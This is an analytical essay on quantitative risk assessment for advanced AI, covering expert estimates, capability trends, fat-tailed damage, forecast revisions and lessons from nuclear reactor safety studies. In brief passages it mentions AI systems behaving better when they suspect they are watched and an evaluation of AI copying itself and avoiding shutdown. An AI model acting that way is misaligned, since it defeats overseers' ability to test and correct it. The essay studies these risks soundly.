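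Claims that damage will be above some amount are easier to defend than claims that it will be below. Any routes to harm or extreme losses that a model leaves out can only add to the damage, so leaving them out can't make a claim that it will exceed $1 billion false. But a company that wants to release an AI system needs to show that the damage will stay below some limit, and any of those omissions could make that claim false.

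In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues are more cautious. They call the results illustrative and suggest using them to compare risks and set priorities, but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Comparisons are safer when an error affects all the scenarios equally. The language model's narrow ranges affected them unequally, apparently helping to turn an increase into a decrease in some scenarios but not others, so even the direction of a result may need checking.

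### Asking for the total instead

In the discussion below *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one reader doubted that breaking the risk into parts was worth the effort. He thought experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described a new AI system in detail and asked them directly how much damage it would cause per year. The experts could then account for things the model leaves out, such as a rush of new attackers when attacks become profitable, or governments stepping in when losses get very high.

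SaferAI replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier, and that experts also agree more readily on the answers. The reader thought the second point was a bad reason, because if experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree with how SaferAI combines the parts, and asking only about the parts hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts may disagree about the total because they are imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help to prevent this confusion.

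Both explanations are plausible, and nobody has compared the two methods on this problem. SaferAI cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in support of detailed questions, but conceded that the studies might not apply and that recombining the answers could cancel any benefit from the detail. SaferAI would like to try both methods and use the direct estimates to find faults in the breakdown. A large gap between the two estimates would show that at least one was wrong.

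In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biosecurity specialists and 22 generalist forecasters directly estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of capability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These estimates may account for routes that a risk model would miss, but they don't show which step AI makes easier. They are also just as hard to check as a model's estimates. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic to support a yearly risk as low as 0.3%.

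### Orders of magnitude instead of point estimates

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask for less precision. They argue that nobody can split a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do when they calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers. An AI system's behaviour may also change with further training or in a new setting. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

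Their assessors therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each typically covering an order of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice. A workbook combines these into a report card for the AI system. Murray and colleagues quote the formula they suggest for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse).

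Suppose an assessor puts these three values between 10% and 100%, between 1% and 10%, and between 0.1% and 1%. Their product is then between one in a million and one in 1,000. If the true values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere in their bands on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of possible products fall within a range whose top is about 46 times its bottom. That range is too wide for many decisions, but readers can see how rough the estimate is, whereas a single figure of $2 million a year looks precise even when it is just as uncertain.

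Bands also lose information, because 11% and 90% fall in the same band while 9% and 11% do not. Because the formula has only three terms, the last one covers everything from an attacker's first attempt to the final damage, including all the steps SaferAI estimates separately. The short formula avoids many questionable conditional probabilities, but it can't show a defender where an attack is most likely to fail. It also has no separate term for how many people will try, or how often.

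### Company frameworks and European rules

AI companies mostly use risk models to decide what to test. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, reports that several member companies have built cyber threat models into their risk management. A web page by the Forum recommends that each threat scenario specify the attacker, the methods, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Companies can then test their systems on the stages where AI would help attackers most.

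The threshold that triggers extra safeguards is usually still a description of a capability. SaferAI quotes one from OpenAI, which is met if an AI system can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Two careful people could disagree about what counts as meaningful, and a company could change its interpretation when the threshold becomes inconvenient. A threshold stated in expected deaths or dollars would be harder to reinterpret, but the company would need an estimate good enough to compare with it. For cyberattacks, it would have little published work to draw on. Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm, and their own model covers a single type of attack.

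European rules push companies towards such models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies that sign the code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation (Future of Life Institute, 2025). SaferAI designed its method for the same four risks, but has tested it thoroughly only on cyberattacks.

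The code often calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, but *A Call for Better Risk Modelling*, a forum post written before enforcement began, argues that the state of the art in risk modelling has severe flaws. A company could therefore follow the code by using the best method available and still have only an informed estimate. The Commission is paying for better models. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (February 2026) announced that the research organisation FAR.AI would lead a group supplying the Commission's AI Office with threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, accompanying benchmarks, and assessments of leading AI systems.

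Older high-risk industries combine probabilities with deterministic rules, which apply however unlikely a failure seems. In aviation, for instance, the target of one in a billion per hour comes with a rule that no single fault may destroy an airliner. The rule protects passengers even if the calculation behind the target is wrong. SaferAI's researchers want AI regulation to combine the two approaches in the same way, and Wisakanto and colleagues agree that the most dependable assurances about advanced AI would be provable. But engineers can check an aircraft for single faults because they know what each part is supposed to do. Developers train an AI system instead of specifying its behaviour, and so far they have no comparable way to rule out a dangerous action.

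## Capabilities and probabilities that change

SaferAI's estimates describe criminals who use the AI systems of late 2025, which much stronger systems had replaced by the following autumn. An estimate can become wrong within a few months of publication. It can also be wrong from the start, if the testers did not get an AI system to do everything it could or if the past rates behind the estimate no longer apply.

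### How fast a capability can change

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 a new model scored 98% on a revised version of the tier, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

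Better AI may help an attacker at several steps at once. In the three-step example, the chances of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4 gave an overall chance of 2%. If a new model raises each of them by half, the overall chance rises to 6.75%, more than three times as high. An analyst who updates only one step gets 3%.

An analyst cannot work out from a mathematics score how much to raise the probability of any step in an attack, because the steps may depend on quite different skills. Measuring how much AI helps people with a particular step requires an experiment with people.

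### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

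The main result was the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

In a risk model, the 5.2% would be the probability that a novice completes one step, the laboratory work, in eight weeks, given a well-equipped laboratory, the right materials in stock and a mid-2025 AI model to consult. With only four successes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Hong and colleagues did not test whether a novice could set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, so a risk model would need other evidence for those steps.

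The trial also does not show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the 95% range for the effect runs from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Some results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

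The statistical model that gives the factor of 1.4 gives a factor of only 1.3 for the three core tasks together. One likely reason is that the people who complete several difficult tasks are mostly the most able, and they have less to gain from help. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the factor of 1.4 to each of three steps, which would nearly triple the chance of completing them all.

Most of these results will soon be out of date. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended, and Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make far fewer of the errors that held participants back in one of the core tasks. The 6.6% figure for people without AI should stay useful longer because it does not depend on any model. An analyst in late 2026 can use it as a baseline, but can only guess how much current models would add to it.

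### What a test score measures

A test shows what the testers got an AI system to do, which may be less than the most it can do. In an extreme example from a news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and almost 100% with an adapter made for it (Buntz, 2026). A risk estimate based on the lower score would be too low if attackers could build a similar adapter.

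How many problems a model solves also depends on how many attempts it gets. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. If the runs had been independent and every problem equally hard, the expected total would have been about 11. The OR rule for independent events overstates the benefit of a second attempt because the model tends to succeed and fail on the same problems.

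*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an AI agent at hacking puzzles without outside help. Eight hours of computing on one high-end chip raised the agent's score on one set of puzzles by more than 40% relative to its original score. Wei puts the cost at about $36 in *The "Bubble" of Risk*. With the same relative increase, an agent that had solved 50 puzzles in 100 would now solve more than 70.

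Testers should not apply that figure to other systems as a standard correction, because it comes from one fairly small model and 36 puzzles written for a high-school competition. Some of the gains also depend on retrying after a failure, and a real target may lock an attacker out. But the result shows that a single score is incomplete unless testers also report how much effort went into it. Wei and colleagues want testers to report how the score rises with the attacker's budget.

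An AI system may also behave better when it suspects that its developers are watching. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes this danger as it arises in training.

Even without this problem, testers can easily miss very rare failures. The research centre points out that billions of trials might not include one, and it hopes to estimate such probabilities from a model's internal workings instead. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active once in 100 cases. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, but as with the reactor's control rods, the true probability could be enormously higher if one unusual input can activate all 20 features together. The centre also reports that its methods had not yet done better than existing ways of sampling rare cases.

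Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once a model solves 97.6% of the problems, the test can hardly measure further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Past rates that no longer apply

The 3/n rule for a record without failures assumes a constant rate. Statisticians call a rate that changes over time non-stationary. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. There is a 97% chance that the first five years will pass without a disaster, but a 71% chance of at least one in the next five. Someone who had only the clean five-year record could not tell this case from one in which the risk stayed at 0.1%.

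A rate can also appear to change when only the records have. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, examined a list of 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people. The list includes about three per century between the years 500 and 750, only one between 735 and 1485, and about one every two years after 2000. Corral thinks this mostly reflects missing records, and names ten epidemics in Spain alone that killed more than 10,000 people each and are not on the list. Some of the change is real, because diseases spread differently now and governments can contain them better. An analyst who wants a yearly rate for the 2030s has to decide which centuries to count, and has little in the list to base that decision on.

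### Averages that depend on the largest event

Many risk models multiply the number of events by the average damage from each. This works badly for heavy-tailed damage, where a few extreme events account for much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α.

Here L is the smallest possible size, and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly larger events become rare. If α is 1, events above a given size become ten times rarer each time that size rises tenfold. Events between L and 10L then add about 2.3L to the mean, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. The mean is also infinite for any α below 1, and for α above 1 it is αL/(α − 1).

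An exponent just above 1 causes a different problem. If α is 1.1, the mean is 11L, but half of that comes from events more than 1,000 times the minimum size, and only about one event in 2,000 is that large. A record of 100 events has a 95% chance of containing none of them. The average in such a record will typically be half the true mean or less, and there is no way to detect the shortfall from the record itself. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) uses a similar distribution to argue against forecasting the mean at all, because the mean is so far out that people almost never observe it.

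Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an epidemic's growth rate can have an ordinary distribution while the number of deaths is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean. Growth compounds, so a modest increase in the rate can make the final toll many times larger. An analyst might therefore estimate the rate quite well and still have no usable average for the number of deaths.

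Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, compiled the list of 72 epidemics that Corral later examined. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths, and without it the mean would be about 3 million. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent of about 0.6, which implies an infinite mean. Since no disease can kill more people than are alive, they adjusted the calculation for that limit and got a mean of 7 million. They argue that governments should plan for the extremes instead of the mean, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest sea levels.

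Corral replied that the data do not establish a tail that heavy. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, fits them just as well and has a finite mean. When he simulated lists of 72 epidemics from such a distribution and ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on them, the results looked the same as those for the real list. The estimated exponent was also unstable, rising from 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths to 0.45 for those with more than 360,000, and above 1 for the very largest. Cirillo and Taleb's own margin of error supports some caution, because it allows exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7.

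The choice of distribution matters a great deal. Corral asked how many people an epidemic that has already killed a million, as COVID-19 had when he first submitted the paper, should be expected to kill in total. Past epidemics that reached a million deaths killed 21 million people on average. The log-normal distribution gives 109 million, and a Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 gives infinity. All three answers come from the same list of epidemics, so the differences between them come from the assumptions. Corral treated this as a mathematical exercise, and much better information was available for COVID-19.

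Corral seems right that 72 incomplete records cannot establish the shape of the tail. He also agrees that the risk from a log-normal tail can be enormous, so his criticism does not make the simple average reliable. Cirillo and Taleb mention that companies' losses from operational failures are similarly erratic. If losses from cyberattacks are also erratic, the average damage per attack in a model like SaferAI's may depend mostly on a few attacks that have not happened yet.

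### Forecasts that moved within months

When past rates are unavailable or out of date, analysts turn to forecasters, whose answers can also change quickly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident" in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

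Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligent AI might come as early as 2027.

The AI Futures Project's main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 2 times as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a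 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but a risk estimate that used the August forecasts was out of date by mid-November, however careful the rest of the analysis was. All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier. A good forecaster's revisions should not go in a predictable direction, although three in a row would go the same way by chance about one time in four.

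Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts somewhat less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Averaging the forecasts of more experts would not have removed this error, because nearly all of them shared it.

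Different steps in the same chain may need corrections in opposite directions, so raising every probability would be a mistake. Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on mathematics tests but overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Before Hong and colleagues had their results, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the novices without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, especially the second.

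### The case for predictable progress

Some researchers think that AI progress is much easier to forecast than these surprises suggest, at least in aggregate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the numerical predictions in their scenario and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. That error is small by the standards of risk assessment, where competent teams have differed by a factor of ten. Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person six hours. Most forecasters had expected three hours, and in October his prediction still looked on track.

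Todd blames some of his worse forecasts on misreading the early scores. If scores tend to double at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but the smaller rise looks negligible on an ordinary chart.

The dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent from smaller models and then appear suddenly in larger ones, raises a similar point. If such jumps are real and unpredictable, testing one model's capabilities offers little reassurance about the next model. Critics answer that some of the jumps come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If each step has the same, independent chance of success, the scores are as follows.

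| Success rate at each step | Score on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The right-hand column barely changes for a long time and then rises sharply. The left-hand column rises gradually, so a tester who measured success at each step would have had plenty of warning.

This explains some jumps, but they can still be dangerous. If an attack fails unless all ten steps succeed, the harm to the victim depends on the right-hand column. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors. If a model's expected success rate at each step is 95%, give or take two percentage points, it would complete the whole task between 48% and 74% of the time. The argument covers only abilities that researchers can break into steps and score separately.

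Smooth trends can also change speed. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of test scores, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that speed, progress that would have taken two years takes about 13 months. Across all developers, models improved 1.4 times as fast as before. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than others.

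Even a perfect forecast of a trend does not establish which point on it matters. Lifland and colleagues had based their predicted dates for automated programming on the length of tasks that AI can complete, but admitted in August that nobody knew what length would be enough, or whether any length would be.

Trends are therefore most useful for the early steps in a chain, such as whether AI that can do a certain kind of task will exist by a given year. Carlsmith's first premise is one such step, as is the first term in Wisakanto and colleagues' formula, the probability that a capability exists. The likely error for these steps is often months or a few years, and analysts can check the trend as new models come out. Trends help much less with the later steps, such as whether people who have the AI can use it successfully, whether attackers choose to try, and how much damage they do. For example,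 an exact forecast of the 2025 mathematics scores would have been little help in predicting how many of the 77 novices with AI would finish their laboratory work.

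## What the method delivers when its number is unreliable

In 1979 the NRC disowned WASH-1400's overall risk estimate but let its staff keep using the method to compare accident sequences. A regulator needs an accurate total to decide whether a reactor is safe enough, but an engineer can often find the reactor's weakest part even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten.

### Finding weak points

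Before WASH-1400, regulators concentrated on dramatic failures such as the sudden break of a large pipe. WASH-1400 drew attention instead to small leaks and operator errors, which later played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island.

A small leak can matter more than a large break. Suppose, for illustration, that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, a small leak occurs once in 1,000, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100 in either case. Small leaks then cause ten times as many melted cores as large breaks. If the cooling fails five times as often as assumed, both risks rise fivefold, and small leaks still cause ten times as many melted cores.

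Fault trees can also draw attention to support systems, such as the power and cooling water that safety equipment needs. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails once in 100 attempts. Both depend on one supply of cooling water, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. Separate faults would disable both pumps only once in 10,000 attempts, so the water supply accounts for about 90% of the risk. A third pump would cut the risk by 9%, while a second, independent water supply would cut it by 91%. The owner can see which to buy without knowing the exact failure rates.

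*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, treats the Reactor Safety Study as the introduction of risk assessment to reactor regulation. According to the NRC, official commissions called for more risk assessment after Three Mile Island. The agency then collected lessons from studies of individual plants. One report used four of these studies, including one of Millstone 3 in Connecticut, to identify what contributed most to the chance of a core melt. In February 1984 the NRC issued a draft that listed insights from such studies and discussed how regulators might use them.

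A ranking of weak points stays the same if an error affects every branch equally, but an error in one branch can change the order. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that reactor risk studies assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed. Suppose a study estimates that a valve fails 3 times in 1,000 and an operator makes a mistake once in 1,000. The owner will replace the valve first. If operators actually make that mistake 10 times in 1,000, the owner should have started with their training.

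Analysts can look for an attacker's most difficult step in a similar way. In the three-step example, the logarithms of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4 show that the steps contribute about 41%, 35% and 23% to stopping the attack. When SaferAI applied this measure to its ransomware scenario, it found that for criminals without AI, gaining extra privileges on a victim's computer was a bigger obstacle than moving from one computer to another. With the AI of late 2025, moving between computers was the bigger obstacle. This result depends on nine experts' estimates, and criminals may find a route that avoids whichever step a company strengthens.

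### Deciding what to study next

A sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when one input changes. Parkinson, Rasmussen and Hinkle (1979) carried one out on WASH-1400 for two power companies, in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Reactor Safety Study*. Rasmussen had led the original WASH-1400 team.

The value of information measures how much a decision would improve if someone learned the true value of an input. In the three-step example, attackers make two attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and each success costs $100 million, so the expected harm is $4 million a year. Suppose the defender can buy a system for $2.5 million a year that halves the chance that an attack succeeds. On the current estimates, it would save $2 million a year, so the defender should not buy it.

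The table uses the ranges from the earlier simulation and treats every value within a range as equally likely.

| Step | Estimate | Range | Expected yearly harm across the range | Yearly value of learning the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | $2 million to $6 million | $62,500 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | $2.4 million to $5.6 million | about $28,000 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | $3 million to $5 million | nothing |

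The three ranges are equally wide, but the relative error of a product depends on the relative errors of its factors. An error of 0.1 is half of the first estimate and only a quarter of the third.

If the first probability is above 0.25, the system saves more than it costs. There is a one-in-four chance of this, and the defender would then gain an average of $250,000 a year by buying the system. Learning the first probability is therefore worth a quarter of that, or $62,500 a year. Learning the third is worth nothing, because even at 0.5 the system would save only the $2.5 million it costs. Brown and Cox state the general rule that information that cannot change a decision has no value, even if it makes predictions more accurate.

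Which research is worth paying for depends on the decision as well as on the uncertainty. If the system cost $6 million a year, no values within the three ranges would justify buying it, so the defender should not pay for any research. At $2.5 million, studying the third step could still be useful alongside studying the first, because high values for both would justify buying the system.

The US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told the National Academies that splitting a terrorist plot into steps (acquiring, processing, fabricating and using nuclear material) helps it direct resources to improving particular estimates. This is sensible, but the least certain estimate is not always the most useful one to improve.

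The calculation also relies on the ranges that experts gave. If the third probability could really be 0.8, the system might save $4 million a year, and a study of that step could be well worth its cost. Experts who are overconfident about a step give too narrow a range, which makes the step look less worth studying even though it may need study the most.

### Opening the claim to audit

Once analysts write down a calculation, reviewers can challenge each input separately. The Lewis committee could object to the square root in WASH-1400's control-rod estimate because Rasmussen's team had shown their calculation. Feynman had no inputs to examine in the Shuttle managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, because they had not calculated it.

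Someone still has to carry out the audit. The outside review of WASH-1400 appeared three years after the study. In its policy statement, the NRC agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate and called proper peer review fundamental to sound technical decisions. Reviewers must also be able to follow the work. According to the NRC, the Lewis committee criticised WASH-1400's "incoherent" language as well as its calculations.

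Secrecy can make an audit impossible, as it did for readers of DHS's relative risks. Even a reviewer with full access who starts from someone else's tree can correct its inputs and still overlook a missing branch, as the mechanics did with the car that would not start.

### Locating a disagreement

Breaking up a question can also show people where they disagree. Carlsmith's six premises did this for the risk from AI. In a later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions that would bring the two sides' views closer together. They recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

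For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, debated online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the public and political response to GPT-4 as the reason.

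The participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that might explain the gap, most of which would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

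That is very little, but the measure is demanding. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and a concerned person who puts it at 25% agree that some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, they will move to 4% and 45%. If it doesn't, they will move to 0.25% and 20%. Both would change their estimates a lot, but the gap between them would be 41 points in the first case and 19.75 in the second. Weighted by the chance of each case, the average gap is still the original 24 points. Unless an answer would leave the sceptic with the higher estimate, a question can narrow the average gap only if the two disagree about how likely that answer is.

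The project was more successful at ruling out explanations. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

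The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group put the chance at 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. Some of it went beyond AI, because the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. More detailed premises are unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts long arguments.

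Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suspects that some of the 250-fold gap comes from expressing risk as a single probability. One person might say 25% because of strong evidence, and another because the tiny amount of evidence they have leans three to one against catastrophe. But the differences over dates suggest that much of the gap is real disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on 38 questions from an earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, so their records have not settled who is right.

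*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, helps show where opinions diverge. The median AI expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The superforecasters' low estimates of existential catastrophe therefore probably reflect doubts about the later steps. The experts' estimates depended heavily on the pace of progress. They put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

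People can disagree widely about a probability and still agree about what to do. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. That is probably right for precautions with few downsides, and learning which figure is correct would then not change the decision. The disagreement would matter for a measure with large downsides, such as a long halt to AI development, which might be worthwhile at 25% but not at 1%.

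### Ranking options

Both the NRC and SaferAI recommended using uncertain risk estimates for comparisons. This works best when the options being compared share the same uncertain parts. In the three-step example, suppose one defence halves the attacker's chance of success at the first step and another cuts the chance at the third step by a quarter. The first defence is better whatever the true probabilities, the number of attempts or the harm from a successful attack, as long as the attackers do not change their plans in response.

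Comparing different targets is more error-prone. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that DHS's formula does not adjust for correlations among the chance of an attack, its chance of success and its consequences. In a later article, Brown and Cox added that such correlations can reverse the ranking.

Suppose a group might attack a power station or a port, and a successful attack on either would cost $100 million. The power station has a 60% chance of being attacked in a given year, and an attack there would succeed half the time. At the port, the chances depend on whether the group has recruited an insider, and there is a 50% chance that it has. With an insider, there is an 80% chance of an attack and a 90% chance that it succeeds. Without one, the chances are 20% and 10%.

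| Target | Average chance of attack | Average chance of success | Expected loss from the averages | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 60% | 50% | $30 million | $30 million |
| Port | 50% | 50% | $25 million | $37 million |

The port is in more danger than the power station because attacks on it are most likely when its defences are weakest. The averages don't reflect this, so using them ranks the power station first. The formula would give the right answer if the middle term were the chance of success in the cases where an attack happens, which is 74% at the port. But an expert who inspects the port's defences and is asked how often they would fail may well say 50%.

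Cox also pointed out that a defender who has ranked the risks correctly still has to work out where spending would reduce them most. If $5 million would reduce the expected loss by $10 million at the power station but by only $2 million at the port, the defender should spend it at the power station, even though the port is in more danger.

Broad categories can reverse a ranking without any correlation. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from Cox and colleagues that uses a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The small spills are rated negligible in severity, so their overall risk is "medium", while the large spill's is "high". But the small spills total 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times the weight of the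 large one. The same could happen in an AI risk assessment that sorts likelihood and severity into bands, especially if frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

### False precision

The main danger of publishing a number is that people will trust it more than its inputs justify. If three experts guess 0.21, 0.26 and 0.41 for the steps of an attack, the product is 2.2386%, which has more digits than the guesses but reflects no additional knowledge. The wording of a report can also make readers too confident. According to the NRC, the Lewis committee complained that the executive summary of WASH-1400 used "soothing tones" and ignored the uncertainty in the estimates, so someone who read only the summary would have had little warning of it.

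Defenders of the method reply that unaided judgement relies on the same guesses without stating them. Someone who refuses to pay $2.5 million a year for the system that halves the chance of a successful attack is acting as if that chance is below 2.5%, even if no one has written this down. NASA's managers still had a probability in mind after the agency gave up risk analysis, and it was about 1/1,500 of the Shuttle's eventual loss rate.

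The reply is partly convincing. But the defender only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 2.5%, which is much easier than estimating it at 2.2386%. People are also more likely to recognise a hunch when it comes without a calculation.

Reacting too strongly against a bad number can also do harm. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's office of reactor regulation, recalled that the agency's 1979 decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". The staff became wary of a tool that had identified the dangers involved in the Three Mile Island accident ten weeks later, although using it more in those weeks would probably not have prevented the accident.

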